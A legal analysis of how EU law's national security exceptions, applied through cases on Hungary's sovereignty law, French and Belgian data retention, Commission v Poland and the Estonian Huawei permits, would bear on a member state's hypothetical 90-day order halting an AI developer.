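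Slovakia therefore kept control over access to its own secrets because the EU had not legislated on them, and Article 4(2) played no part in that conclusion. The same argument could work for governments elsewhere, but it would not easily support a halt order. The Slovak court had asked only about the Charter, not about the Treaty freedoms, which apply even where the EU has passed no specific law. An AI developer that sells to customers in other member states can invoke those freedoms directly.

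### Hungary's sovereignty law

A pending case could clarify how Article 4(2) affects the Treaty freedoms themselves. In December 2023 Hungary passed a law creating a Sovereignty Protection Office to identify people and organisations serving foreign interests, especially with foreign money, in ways that might influence voters. The Office could demand any information, including personal data, and publish its findings, and no court could review its investigations. The Commission sued a year later. The Official Journal's *Action brought on 4 December 2024* (2025) lists the provisions the Commission relied on, beginning with the freedoms of establishment, services and capital in Articles 49, 56 and 63 TFEU.

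Hungary replied that its sovereignty, national identity and national security gave it exclusive power to pass such a law. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who had also written the Opinion in the Austrian passport case, advised the Court on 12 February 2026 to reject this argument. According to the press release on her Opinion, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Kokott* (2026), the Office's investigative powers were legally binding and could affect cross-border business that the freedoms protect. That was enough to bring the law within EU law, even though Hungary had aimed it at political influence and not at trade.

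She then accepted much of what Hungary said about the law's purpose. In her view, a state may legitimately act against disinformation from abroad and covert attempts to steer its politics for foreign interests, but the law failed because some of the Office's powers went further than that aim required. She also thought that the law interfered with freedom of expression and association and broke the GDPR.

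The Court itself does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so it has not yet addressed Article 4(2) in this case, and it may never do so. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) reports that parliament voted overwhelmingly on 30 June to close the Office, which the previous government had created. The vote does not automatically end the case, because the Court judges an infringement as it stood at the end of the last deadline the Commission set before suing. But the Commission can withdraw the action.

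If the judges follow Kokott's Opinion, their ruling would be a more useful precedent for an AI developer than the telecoms judgments. It would establish that interfering with cross-border services for a reason unconnected with trade is enough to make EU law apply, even when a state pleads national security. A halt order would interfere in that way, as the Hungarian law did. Until the Court rules, a developer can cite the Opinion only as persuasive advice. The Hungarian law was also easy to challenge because it let an office with vague powers act freely against critics of the government. A narrow order based on evidence about a single model would deserve more sympathy from the judges, though mainly when they consider whether it was justified.

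### What remains with the states

States still decide what their essential security interests are. The Court seldom rejects a government's view of what threatens its security. It accepted that Austria could treat passports as a security matter, and Kokott accepted Hungary's concern about foreign interference. In both cases, the problem was the measures the government chose. A member state could therefore decide that advanced AI endangers its security, and nothing in these cases suggests that it would need its neighbours to agree.

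In the relocation judgment, however, the Court held that a state cannot determine the scope of its public order and national security requirements without any control by the EU institutions. The government chooses which interest to protect, but a court can check whether it meets the legal definition of national security and whether the facts support the claim.

Work that states' own security services do with their own means also stays with the states alone. The 2020 judgments left direct interception outside the ePrivacy Directive, and the GDPR does not cover activities that a state carries out to safeguard national security. After *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde*, work qualifies only if a public body does it and the work itself serves national security. If a national cyber agency uses its own computers to test whether an AI model can break into power stations, that work probably qualifies.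 But an order to stop the developer, even if based on those tests, would restrict a private company's business.

The core of military organisation belongs to the states. *Dory*, which left male conscription in Germany outside Community law, still stands. But that core may be small, since under *B.K.* even a soldier's hours in barracks can come under an EU directive when the army is doing routine work. A rough way to reconcile the two cases is that states decide how to defend themselves, while EU employment law can govern the army as an employer so long as it does not hamper that defence.

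The line is hard to draw in places. Conscription takes months or years out of a young man's working life, a far greater burden than lower pay for stand-by hours, but EU law covered only the lighter burden. As in the earlier army cases, the kind of decision mattered more than its effect on the individual. An AI developer could not bring a measure within EU law simply by showing that it suffered a heavy loss.

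Some decisions about AI would fall within this core. A government can decide whether its army uses AI to select targets, and it can switch off a system that the army built. It could probably also decide that the armed forces will not rely on a certain kind of model. Stopping a civilian developer with no defence contract is very different from these decisions. The Court has never treated an industry as military organisation just because an army might one day depend on its products. A government might argue that controlling advanced AI is part of defending the country because AI will determine who wins the next war, but the same argument could be made about steel, microchips or energy.

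The exception for exceptional events in *B.K.* is less promising for a government than it first looks. It covers measures indispensable to the safety of the whole community, but the Court formulated it for military activities under a directive that excludes certain public service work, and the Treaty freedoms contain no matching exclusion. A government could still borrow the underlying idea, that ordinary rules should not stop a state from averting a catastrophe, as part of its justification.

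### Article 72: law and order

The Court denies that the Treaties contain a general security exception, so a government would look for an express one. Apart from the public security exceptions to the freedoms, the TFEU has three main ones, in Articles 72, 346 and 347, and a special court procedure in Article 348.

Article 72 TFEU sounds the broadest, but it qualifies only the Title of the Treaty on borders, asylum, immigration and cooperation between courts and police forces. It provides that "this Title" does not affect the states' responsibilities for maintaining law and order and safeguarding internal security.

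Even within that title, the Court reads Article 72 strictly. In the relocation cases it treated the clause as a derogation that a state can use only if it proves it is necessary in the particular case, although the words "shall not affect" could easily suggest an exclusion. Poland and Hungary had relied on general fears about who might arrive, but the Court required evidence about individuals.

Article 72 would not plausibly support an order to halt civilian AI development, because the developer's case would rest on the freedom to provide services, which is in a different part of the Treaty. The article might matter if police in one member state asked another for help investigating the company, but only to that request.

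### Article 346: secrets and arms

Under Article 346(1)(a), a state does not have to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. Under Article 346(1)(b), a state may take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material.

The Court requires a state to prove its case even where the Treaty's words "it considers" seem to leave the judgment to the government. The passport case is the clearest example of this strictness. Austria had to show that the exception was necessary, and the Court examined one by one the safeguards that Austria could have put into a tender. Article 4(2) contains no such phrase, so a government has reason to doubt that the Court would show it more deference there.

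Paragraph 1(a) could help a government protect intelligence about an AI model, such as the name of an informant inside the company or details of a weakness the model had found in military networks. But it concerns the supply of information and does not authorise a state to close a business. A government would use it to keep its evidence secret while justifying the order on another basis.

Paragraph 1(b) authorises measures against producers only for products on a list that the Council drew up on 15 April 1958, which includes firearms, missiles, warships and military electronic equipment. The Council can change the list by a unanimous vote. Despite the list's age, software in a missile guidance system might well count as part of a listed product, but a general-purpose AI model is not on the list.

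AI's dual use does not solve the government's problem. In a 2012 Finnish case about a turntable that the armed forces bought for electromagnetic measurements, the Court held that when equipment has largely identical civilian uses, a military buyer's intention to use it for military purposes is not enough. The equipment's own characteristics must show that it was specially designed, developed or substantially modified for those purposes. A civilian model that a hostile army could misuse would fail this test, but a version that the company had adapted to steer drones in combat might pass.

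Measures under paragraph 1(b) also must not harm competition in the internal market for products not intended for specifically military purposes. An order to keep a civilian model offline would harm that competition. The clause could therefore cover at most the drone version, and the government would need another ground for stopping the civilian one.

### Article 347: war and serious disturbances

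Article 347 deals with emergencies. It requires the states to consult one another, so that together they can limit the damage to the internal market when one of them has to take measures in any of these situations:

- serious internal disturbances that affect the maintenance of law and order;
- war, or serious international tension that constitutes a threat of war;
- obligations that the state has accepted for the purpose of maintaining peace and international security.

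Unlike Article 346, Article 347 TFEU names no products, so an order about civilian AI could fall within it, but the threshold may be hard to meet. In the only well-known litigation on the clause, Greece had closed its border to most trade with the newly independent Republic of Macedonia in February 1994 because it objected to the country's name, flag and constitution. Advocate General Francis Jacobs thought that "serious internal disturbances" meant something close to a total collapse of internal security, far worse than ordinary civil unrest.

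An alarming test result from an unreleased model would fall far short of that standard. It would be different if a model were already disabling hospitals and power grids and the police were losing control of the streets. By then, a government would also have a strong case under the ordinary public security exceptions, so Article 347 might add little.

A threat of war could be a more realistic route. Jacobs was much more deferential on this point than the Court has been under Articles 72 and 346. He thought judges had few standards for assessing whether Greece faced a threat of war and should look at the situation from Greece's point of view. He advised the Court to dismiss the Commission's case. If two powers were close to war over an AI project, a government hosting part of that project could make a similar argument for stopping it. But the Court never ruled on his advice, and it has since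 become more demanding about security claims in general.

Article 347's reference to international obligations could also become relevant if a member state joined a treaty, meant to preserve peace, under which governments promised to stop training models above a certain level of capability. An order carrying out that promise would fit the article's wording quite well, even without unrest or a threat of war. A unilateral halt order would not, because the state would be acting on its own assessment rather than on an obligation it had accepted.

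### Article 348: the accelerated court action

Article 348 gives the Commission a quicker way to challenge a state that relies on these clauses. If measures under Article 346 or 347 distort competition in the internal market, the Commission must examine with the state how to adjust them to the Treaty rules. The Commission or another member state can also go directly to the Court of Justice if it thinks a government is misusing its powers under either article. The Court rules on such cases in private. In an ordinary infringement case, the Commission must first send the government a formal letter and a reasoned opinion, and give it time to comply.

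If a government defended its halt order under Article 4(2) or the public security exceptions, without mentioning Article 346 or 347, the Commission would have no obvious basis for using Article 348. It would have to follow the ordinary infringement procedure, which normally takes years.

Even the faster action may be too slow for a 90-day order. The Commission sued Greece in April 1994 and asked the Court to suspend the embargo in the meantime, but the Court refused that June. Greece lifted most of the embargo in October 1995 after reaching an agreement with its neighbour, and the Commission dropped the case before judgment. An AI developer that wanted its model back online within weeks would have to persuade a national judge to suspend the order.

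## Have governments and national courts accepted the Court's reading?

Several governments have not accepted the Court's reading. In 2021 the French government asked the country's highest administrative court to disregard the Court of Justice, and the member states tried to write a wider national security exclusion into EU legislation. National courts have been more willing to follow the Court of Justice, though the French court reserved the right to depart from EU law in a future case.

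### The case against the Court

The governments' best argument is the wording. When the Treaties let a state depart from an EU rule, they usually name the permitted grounds and attach conditions. The last sentence of Article 4(2) has no conditions, and "sole" suggests that nobody else shares the responsibility. If the Court can decide that a security measure went further than necessary, it has arguably taken over part of a decision that the Treaty left to the state.

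The Court's reading also gives the sentence little effect. States could restrict free movement on public security grounds long before 2007. If the new sentence merely confirmed that they could protect themselves under EU supervision, governments made the effort to add it without changing the law.

The remaining objection is that national governments, rather than judges in Luxembourg, should decide what national security requires. The judges have no intelligence service to brief them, and voters cannot remove them if they forbid a measure that would have prevented an attack, whereas a minister who misjudges a threat can lose office.

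The Court's reasoning has made these objections easier to make. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* welcomes EU control over security surveillance but finds the Court's route to it "far from robust". In its 2009 ruling on Ireland's challenge to an EU directive on data retention, the Court treated retention by providers as a commercial matter, separate from what the police later did with the data. That helped it uphold the directive as an internal-market law. In *Tele2* (2016), it held that the ePrivacy Directive covered police access as well, since providers kept the data only so that the authorities could obtain it. Governments can fairly complain that the Court used the distinction between retention and access when it upheld an EU law, then dropped it in a case where doing so restricted national laws.

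### The settlement offered to Britain

In February 2016 all 28 governments endorsed something close to the broad reading. David Cameron, the British prime minister, had asked for changes to his country's membership before a referendum on leaving. The European Council's *Conclusions* (2016) set out the deal that national leaders offered him, which stated that Article 4(2) was not a derogation from EU law and should therefore not be interpreted restrictively.

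This text is better evidence than the British White Paper of 2007 because every government agreed to it. They agreed three years after *ZZ*, in which the Court held that state security did not make EU law inapplicable. But the text does not say that every national security measure lies outside EU law. A court could read the clause generously and still require a state to justify an order to a private company.

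The deal was to take effect only when Britain told the other governments that it had decided to stay. On 23 June 2016 British voters chose to leave, and the deal lapsed. Even if it had taken effect, it would not have amended the Treaties, and the Court would still have had the final authority to interpret Article 4(2). A government can cite the deal as a sign of what the member states once thought, but not as law.

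### French Data Network

After the 2020 judgment, the French case went back to the Conseil d'État. Between January and April 2021, the government asked its judges to ignore the Court of Justice's answer. It argued that the Court had acted ultra vires, plainly exceeding the Union's powers by encroaching on powers that Article 4(2) leaves to the states.

In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling on bond purchases by the European Central Bank. Ziller (2021), in *The Conseil d'Etat refuses to follow the Pied Piper of Karlsruhe*, suspects that this decision inspired the French plea and notes that no French court had faced such a request before.

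In *French Data Network et autres* (21 April 2021), the Conseil d'État held that an administrative court may not check whether the Court of Justice has respected the division of powers between the Union and the member states, or treat the Court's rulings as non-binding on that ground (point 8).

The government had a second argument, based on the French Constitution, and the judges accepted its premise. They described a reserve that works as follows:

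- A claimant shows that a French rule conflicts with an EU directive or regulation.
- The government replies that setting the French rule aside would leave a constitutional requirement without effective guarantees.
- The judges ask whether EU law protects that requirement to an equivalent degree.
- If it does not, and the government is right about the effect, they keep the French rule to the extent that the Constitution demands.

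The requirements the government invoked included safeguarding the nation's fundamental interests, fighting terrorism and finding criminals. The Conseil d'État held that EU law does not protect these requirements to an equivalent degree, because they fall exclusively or essentially within the states' powers (point 10). In the same paragraph it quoted Article 4(2), which had not taken the French rules outside EU law but now helped to support a national limit on how EU law could affect them.

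The judges did not need the reserve, because they found that EU law allowed most of what the government wanted. They accepted that France faced a serious, genuine and present threat. Six attacks in 2020 had killed seven people and injured eleven, and the authorities had already foiled two more in 2021. They held that this threat justified making operators keep everybody's traffic and location data for a year. The only flaw they found in the rules on national security was that the government did not have to reassess the threat regularly, at least once a year. The judges gave it six months to add this requirement. Meanwhile, operators had to keep storing the data, and French law punished refusal with up to a year in prison and a fine of €75,000.

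The judges measured the threat against all the interests listed in France's internal security code, including major economic, industrial and scientific ones. They mentioned terrorism, extremist groups, industrial espionage and attempts to poach experts from French companies. This seems broader than the Court of Justice's 2020 definition, which requires a danger of serious destabilisation that the loss of a few engineers to a foreign rival would rarely create.

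The same rules also required general retention of this data to fight crime, which the Court of Justice had ruled out. The government argued that the Constitution required it anyway. The French judges were not persuaded by the Court's alternative, targeted retention. Operators told them that phone masts do not follow geographical boundaries and that traffic data cannot be sorted by category of person. No one can know in advance who will commit a murder as a first offence, either. But the judges thought that prosecutors could order operators to preserve data already stored for national security, and then use it against serious crime. They therefore found no conflict with the Constitution for as long as the threat to national security lasted. They held general retention for fighting crime unlawful and gave the government six months to end it.

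Less than a year later, the CJEU rejected that solution in the Irish murder case. It held that police investigating serious crime may not use data that providers have retained in bulk for national security. The French judges had relied on such access to avoid a conflict, so a French government could now argue that the conflict exists.

Commentators disagree about how defiant the French judgment was. Ziller calls it a classic statement of the Constitution's place in French law and thinks the important part is the refusal to review the Court's powers. EDRi's *France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term* sides with the claimants and calls the result a "security Frexit". Turmo, in *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection*, thinks the reserve could do more damage than open defiance. In earlier French cases, the reserve let the Constitution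 prevail where the Constitution protected a right better than EU law did, but it could now let the state protect privacy less than EU law does. A government that had lost in Luxembourg could also try again before judges who are closer to the national executive.

Ziller is right about the immediate result, since the judges applied EU law and annulled part of the rules. Turmo is more convincing about later cases. The Conseil d'État also advises the government on its bills, and within weeks of its judgment it was reviewing amendments that responded to it.

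### The Belgian Constitutional Court

Belgium's Constitutional Court ruled on 22 April 2021, one day after the French decision, and had received the same answer from the Court of Justice. The Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 57/2021* (2021) held that data retention had to become the exception rather than the rule, and annulled the central provisions of the Belgian law.

The government asked the Cour constitutionnelle to save at least the retention of IP addresses and customers' identities, which the Court of Justice allows on certain conditions. The judges refused because the law rested on general retention of all data and did not separate the data as the Court of Justice required, and they left it to parliament to write a new law. The government also asked them to keep the old law in force temporarily so that the police could go on working. They refused that too, because the Court of Justice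 had said that national judges could not do so.

Diritti Comparati's *The Belgian Constitutional Court's data retention judgment* says that the court "loyally" applied the ruling, as it usually does. But the court has set a limit in principle, holding in 2016 that a transfer of powers to an international organisation could not override Belgium's constitutional identity. When it referred the retention case in 2018, it also remarked that most states were struggling to comply with the existing case law, which looked very much like an invitation to reconsider it.

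The two laws differed, and the Belgian judges did not decide whether a terrorist threat could have justified retention for a limited period. In practice, though, French operators had to keep retaining data under partly unlawful rules, while the Belgian obligation ended. Irish and German courts also sent the Court new questions. In an Opinion published by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021), the Advocate General treated these as further evidence of concern about the case law in some member states.

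### The ePrivacy Regulation

Governments also tried to change the legislation the Court was interpreting. The Commission had proposed an ePrivacy Regulation in 2017 to replace the 2002 directive. In February 2021 the Council adopted a negotiating position that excluded national security and defence activities "regardless of who is carrying out those activities". *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* reports that the exclusion expressly covered private operators acting at a public authority's request. The Court had made the directive's scope depend on who acts, and the Council's wording would have removed that test.

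The EU legislature is entitled to narrow its own laws in this way, but it was unclear how much the change would achieve. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, objected that it would fragment the rules and that the GDPR would continue to apply anyway. The Court might also have held that a provider storing customers' data was still not carrying out a national security activity.

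The Court never had to rule on the exclusion in the proposed ePrivacy Regulation because Parliament and the Council could not agree on the text, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The 2002 ePrivacy Directive therefore remains in force, and the Court's interpretation of it still applies. The AI Act, however, does contain a comparable exclusion for national security.

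For an AI developer, the episode shows that the Council and Parliament can take a subject out of a directive or regulation but cannot remove the freedom to provide services, which is in the Treaty. Only a Treaty amendment could do that, and every member state would have to ratify it.

### What can be said for the Court

The main reply to the governments is that their reading would let a state escape any EU rule by invoking national security. A government that wanted to protect a national company could call its foreign rival a security risk, and no court could ask for evidence under EU law. The other states have given up their own right to exclude competitors in this way, so they have an interest in having such claims reviewed. Without review, it would also be hard to verify a government's claim that abuse is rare.

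Sole responsibility for a task also doesn't necessarily mean freedom from legal limits. The states are responsible for direct taxation, for example, but the Court has long required them to respect the free-movement rules when they tax people. The comparison isn't perfect, because no Treaty article calls taxation a state's sole responsibility. The sentence on sole responsibility for national security still has a purpose on the Court's reading, because it is an obstacle to any attempt by the Union to run national security itself. It has also affected results, since the Court relied on Article 4(2) when it widened the exceptions for soldiers in *B.K.* and when it ranked national security above fighting crime.

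The objection about expertise is somewhat weaker because French judges assessed the threat to France. The Court of Justice set the legal standard and left a national court or an independent body to check whether the threat met it. The French judges requested evidence from the government, held an oral session on 22 March 2021 and accepted the government's account of the danger. The Court of Justice mainly reviews a state's chosen means and tends to defer on the threat itself.

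But choosing the means also takes expertise. If the French judges were right about phone masts and first-time offenders, the Court of Justice had recommended a form of data retention that could not work. A judge might likewise suggest that an AI developer restrict who can use a model instead of taking it offline, without knowing whether the restriction would be effective. Courts therefore have good reason to be cautious about proposing alternatives, but this doesn't show that a government should be excused from explaining why it rejected them.

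### Commission v Poland

The Court has since ruled on whether national judges may reject its judgments. In July and October 2021, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that some of the Court's rulings and interim orders on judicial independence exceeded the Union's powers and conflicted with the Polish Constitution. The Commission sued Poland. By the end of the written procedure, Poland had fully accepted the Commission's complaints, but the Court still had to decide whether Poland had breached EU law.

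On 18 December 2025, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union found against Poland in *Commission v Poland* (C-448/23), as summarised in the Court's case-law digest for that month. It held that national courts cannot decide for themselves where the Union's powers end. A national court that doubts that the Union has a power, or thinks that the Court's interpretation disregards Article 4(2), must refer the question to the Court and may not refuse to apply the ruling. The Court also relied on the opening words of Article 4(2), on the equality of the member states, reasoning that they could not be equal before the Treaties if each could set its own measures above EU law.

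The judgment concerned national identity and judicial independence, so the Court did not interpret the sentence on national security. But its reasoning covers any claim that the Court has exceeded its powers, including the one France made in 2021. The reasoning probably also rules out using the French reserve, because the Court held that a state cannot rely even on its constitution to undermine EU law. The Conseil d'État could reply that its authority comes from the French Constitution, over which the Court has no say.

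Critics will find the result circular, since the Court has confirmed that it decides how far its own powers reach. But if each member state decided this for itself, there could be up to 27 different answers, which would be awkward for a company selling in every member state. The Court cannot annul a national judgment. If a supreme court refused to comply, the Commission would have to sue the state and, if necessary, seek fines.

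### A developer in its home court

The company facing the 90-day halt order would have to start in the national courts, and these cases suggest that open defiance of the Court of Justice would not be its main problem there. A French government could invoke the constitutional reserve but would seldom need to, because EU law already lets a state restrict services for public security. The judges could therefore uphold a well-supported order while still following the Court's rulings.

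The greater risk for the company is that its home court will apply the EU test generously in the government's favour. A court that counts industrial espionage among the threats to national security may readily accept that a powerful AI model is one too. The court might also find the order flawed but leave it in force while the government corrects it, as happened to the French operators. Two of them, Free and Free Mobile, brought their own claims in October 2018 and won a partial annulment and €1,500 each in costs, but they still had to keep the data.

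If the national judges were considering disregarding EU law altogether, *Commission v Poland* would give the company a strong argument that they must first refer the question to the Court of Justice. A court of last resort generally has to refer an unresolved question of EU law in any case. Ziller leaves open whether the Conseil d'État should have sent a second set of questions before ruling in 2021.

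But a reference can take years. The Conseil d'État sent its questions in July 2018, received the answers in October 2020 and decided the case in April 2021. At that pace, a 90-day order would have expired more than two years before the company learned whether EU law applied to the order, though urgent cases can move much faster.

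## How has the rule been applied to security orders against private companies?

The closest case to a halt order is *Elisa Eesti* (C-354/24), in which Estonia gave a private mobile operator deadlines to stop using Huawei equipment. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, although Jones Day's *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures* (2026) expected a judgment before the end of the year. For now the best guide is Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta's Opinion of 19 March 2026. She thinks EU law applies, and that a state may shut out a supplier for security reasons if it has assessed the specific risk.

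### Estonia's permits for Huawei equipment

Elisa Eesti is a subsidiary of the Finnish group Elisa Oyj and one of three nationwide mobile operators in Estonia. Elisa Eesti's core network, which manages all the traffic, uses equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*. The dispute concerns the antennas and base stations that phones connect to (the radio network), which Huawei supplied.

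Under Estonian law, an operator needs permission to use hardware or software in its network, and the equipment must not endanger national security. The authorities use 12 criteria to decide whether a manufacturer is high-risk. Several concern the manufacturer's home country rather than its products, such as whether that country has carried out cyberattacks on EU member states, or controls the company without independent courts to restrain it.

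In March 2022 Elisa asked to keep its existing Huawei equipment for 2G to 4G and to introduce Huawei equipment for 5G that June. *Estonia / Tallinn Administrative Court / Case No. 3-22-2556, CJEU Case C-354/24*, a case note from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, reports that in October a government cybersecurity council found that all of the equipment threatened national security. In November the office for consumer protection and technical supervision issued the permits the council had proposed, which ran until 31 December 2025 for 5G and 31 December 2029 for the older networks. Elisa sued on 1 December.

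The authorities' main reason was that Huawei had made the equipment, not that any component had a particular flaw. Elisa replied that they had not shown that a risk existed, how likely it was to materialise or what damage it could do. It also complained of unequal treatment, because operators without Huawei equipment had nothing to replace. The government answered that every operator needed a permit. A government that stopped one AI developer while competitors went on training would find that answer harder to give, and would have to explain why that company's model was more dangerous than its competitors' models.

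The Tallinn Administrative Court referred six questions in May 2024. Their official text is in EUR-Lex's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Tallinna Halduskohus (Estonia)* (2024). In plainer words, the judges asked:

1. Does the European Electronic Communications Code, the main EU directive on telecoms, cover a permit rule that is meant to protect national security?
2. If so, does Article 4(2) TEU still make the rule a purely national matter to which the Code does not apply?
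3. If the Code does apply, does the rule restrict the freedom to provide networks and services?
4. If it does, must a court disregard the rule when the state has not notified it to the Commission?
5. Can the authorities refuse equipment without examining what it does in the network, and whether the risks they see in the manufacturer and its home country really extend to that equipment?
6. Does a permit that ends before lawfully bought equipment has reached the end of its useful life deprive the owner of property?

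The Commission and seven other member states, including France, Sweden and Denmark, submitted arguments. The case mattered to them because the Court had never ruled on a ban on a 5G supplier, and several of these governments had restricted Huawei or were considering it.

### Why EU law applied

Ćapeta answered yes to the first question, because the Code requires states to ensure that networks and services are secure, and hardware and software are part of a network. Estonia was therefore regulating something that the Code already governed. On the second question, MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* reports that she relied on the Court's settled formula about national security, which she took from *protectus*, the Slovak security clearance case. She did not think that the Code's own clause preserving states' actions for public security and defence exempted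 the permit rule from the Code.

A government defending a halt order could reasonably argue that this case depended largely on the Code. Under the Code, states must protect their networks, so Estonia was partly carrying out a task under EU law when it limited Huawei's equipment. The Court of Justice of the European Union notes in its summary of the Opinion that EU and national security interests "converge" here. Those interests might not converge when a single government decides, on its own evidence, that a training run has to stop.

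The fifth question, as the Tallinn judges wrote it, was closer to that situation. They asked whether, if Article 4(2) took the permit rule outside the Code, the rule would be compatible with proportionality and with Article 36 TFEU, the public security exception to the free movement of goods. They assumed that the Treaty freedoms might still bind Estonia even if the Code did not, and a developer challenging a halt order may need to rely on that point. But Ćapeta had already found that the Code applied, so she reformulated the question around the Code and did not have to decide whether the Treaty would have been enough by itself. If the Court agrees with her on the Code, it can avoid the issue in the same way.

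Her Opinion still helps the developer on another point, because her approach makes it hard to argue that the gravest threats fall outside the Treaty exceptions. The Code allows restrictions on the grounds listed in Article 52(1) TFEU, which also apply to the freedom to provide services. That article mentions public security but not national security. According to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026), Ćapeta regarded the security of telecoms networks as part of a state's public security, and so assessed a national security measure under the ordinary public security exception.

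### A restriction, not a condition

The Code gives companies the freedom to provide networks, subject to conditions that it lays down. Judges would review the permit rule less closely if it were one of these conditions than if it were a restriction on the freedom. Ćapeta called it a restriction. Security in general is a condition under the Code, but the measures a state chooses to achieve it may restrict the freedom, and the state must then justify them. She thought that treating all such measures as conditions would make it too easy for states to obstruct a market that the Code was meant to open.

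A halt order would be easier to classify as a restriction than the permit rule in Elisa's case. That rule was a restriction because it made mobile services harder or less attractive to provide, even though Elisa could still sell them using another manufacturer's equipment. A developer that has to keep its model offline cannot provide its service at all.

Elisa had hoped to win on procedure as well, since Estonia had allegedly not told the Commission about the permit rule. Ćapeta advised that a restriction of this kind should be notified but remains valid if the state fails to do so, because the Code doesn't make it depend on the Commission's approval or on a waiting period. (A separate EU directive on technical regulations does require states to wait, and national courts must disregard rules that a state adopted without notifying them under it.)

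### How specific the risk has to be

Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash* reports Ćapeta's view that the restriction is justified only if the risk is "genuine, present and sufficiently serious in the particular case". The authorities may treat manufacturers from outside the EU differently from European ones, but they may not act on a general suspicion or on geopolitics alone. They must assess the equipment, the operator's intended use of it and the risks of that use.

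Lawyers have described this duty in stronger and weaker terms. According to Pinsent Masons' *Caveats to national security block on telecoms components, says CJEU Advocate General*, the authorities must check whether a foreign state's risks can be attributed to the supplier, whether the supplier's risks affect the specific components, and how important those components are in the network. MediaLaws quotes a less strict passage, in which the analysis "may involve, for example" risks related to the type of equipment, its manufacturer or the manufacturer's home state. Covington adds that Ćapeta broadly approved of the level of detail Estonia's system requires.

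The weaker reading is probably closer to what Ćapeta meant. A state can give a lot of weight to who made the equipment, as long as it explains why the manufacturer matters for that particular equipment. Estonia could still lose, because Ćapeta left it to the Tallinn judges to decide whether the assessment was good enough, and Elisa says nobody ever analysed its equipment in detail.

Ćapeta also accepted that the EU courts cannot assess the risk from a manufacturer, because this takes deep technical, political and security knowledge. The national authorities must give reasonable explanations, which national judges then review. Estonia's authorities could cite a joint risk assessment and a "toolbox" of recommended 5G security measures, both produced by the member states and the Commission. They could also point out that the Commission had identified Huawei as posing materially higher risks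 than other suppliers. None of these documents was binding, but they made it difficult to dismiss Estonia's worry as a pretext.

A government that stopped an AI model might have more specific evidence than Estonia had, but less outside support. Estonia had to infer what the equipment might do from who had made it, whereas a government that had tested a model and found that it could break into the control systems of power stations would have evidence about the model itself. If no other state or EU body had reached a similar conclusion, however, a judge would have less to compare the government's finding with. An order against every developer with Chinese investors would look very much like the general suspicion that Ćapeta rejects.

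### Property and compensation

Elisa called the time limits a de facto expropriation. Article 17(1) of the Charter distinguishes between depriving owners of their property, which requires fair compensation, and regulating how they use it. Ćapeta thought Estonia had only limited the use of the equipment, because Elisa still owned it and could keep using it until the permits expired.

The company normally gets no compensation, but the national court may award it if the burden is disproportionately heavy, even when the restriction was necessary. Covington's headline was that compensation "is not required", while Jones Day listed a "right to fair compensation" among the Opinion's main points, and both have some basis. According to MediaLaws, the factors the court should consider include whether the operator had enough time to adapt, counted from the day the government first proposed the law rather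 than the day of the decision, and whether a prudent operator would have foreseen the risk.

Elisa nominally had just over three years from the decision to the 5G deadline, and just over seven for the older equipment. The company facing the 90-day halt order would have no time to adapt, because the order would take effect at once. But it would keep its chips and model and could use them again after three months, so a court would be unlikely to call the order a deprivation. Its claim for compensation would depend on how much it lost in those months and whether it should have expected a government to intervene. A developer that had warned the public about the dangers of advanced AI might struggle to claim surprise.

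Scott Marcus, an economist at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Courthouse News that replacing banned equipment may cost operators far more than most experts have assumed.

Elisa's lawsuit also shows that a company may gain little from being right about EU law, even with three years' notice. The 5G permit expired eleven weeks before Ćapeta delivered her Opinion. By then Elisa had replaced most of its network equipment with Nokia's.

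Her standards may eventually apply to the EU as well. The Commission has proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let it require operators across the Union to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment. Marc Salevic, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argues that EU legislation would have to meet the same standards because they come from the Treaties and the Charter.

### Outside the directive but not outside EU law

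Six months after Ćapeta's Opinion, another Advocate General reached a similar result by different reasoning. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Lithuania passed a law that lets public bodies exclude companies from tenders on national security grounds. Autovici lost its chance at a contract to sell and lease cars because the competent authority said the company had links with foreign entities considered a threat. The state railway excluded Skinest Baltija from a tender for railway equipment based on similar information and two 2018 government decrees that had barred the railway from signing earlier contracts with the company. Lithuania's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether such exclusions were lawful.

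EU procurement directives list the grounds on which a public buyer may exclude a bidder, and attach conditions to them. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusions de l'avocat général à la Cour Andrea Biondi* (2026), Advocate General Biondi's Opinion of 8 September 2026 in *Autovici* and *Skinest Baltija* (C-271/25 and C-334/25) treats Lithuania's security grounds as separate from those lists. The directives' rules on exclusion would therefore not apply to them. But he thinks the exclusions remain subject to EU law in general, because EU law governs public procurement. The Court has not yet ruled.

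In Biondi's view, Lithuania must give the company these guarantees:

- The authority assesses the individual case, in the light of proportionality and fundamental rights.
- Its evidence is recent enough to show a current threat, and is relevant to the contract in question.
- The company can give its views and see the file, as far as national security allows.
- It learns at least the substance of the decision and the reasons for it.
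- It can challenge the decision before a judge who has access to everything, including classified material.

He leaves the rest to Lithuania. It decides which body assesses its security needs, and that body's conclusions can bind the public buyer. Lithuania also decides, case by case, how long an exclusion should last.

In most of the earlier cases, either an EU act covered the measure or EU law did not apply at all. Biondi adds a third possibility, that a security measure can fall outside a directive's detailed rules but still have to respect proportionality, the rights of the defence and access to a court. On that view, if the EU legislation on AI turned out not to cover a halt order, the government could not assume that the order was free from EU law altogether.

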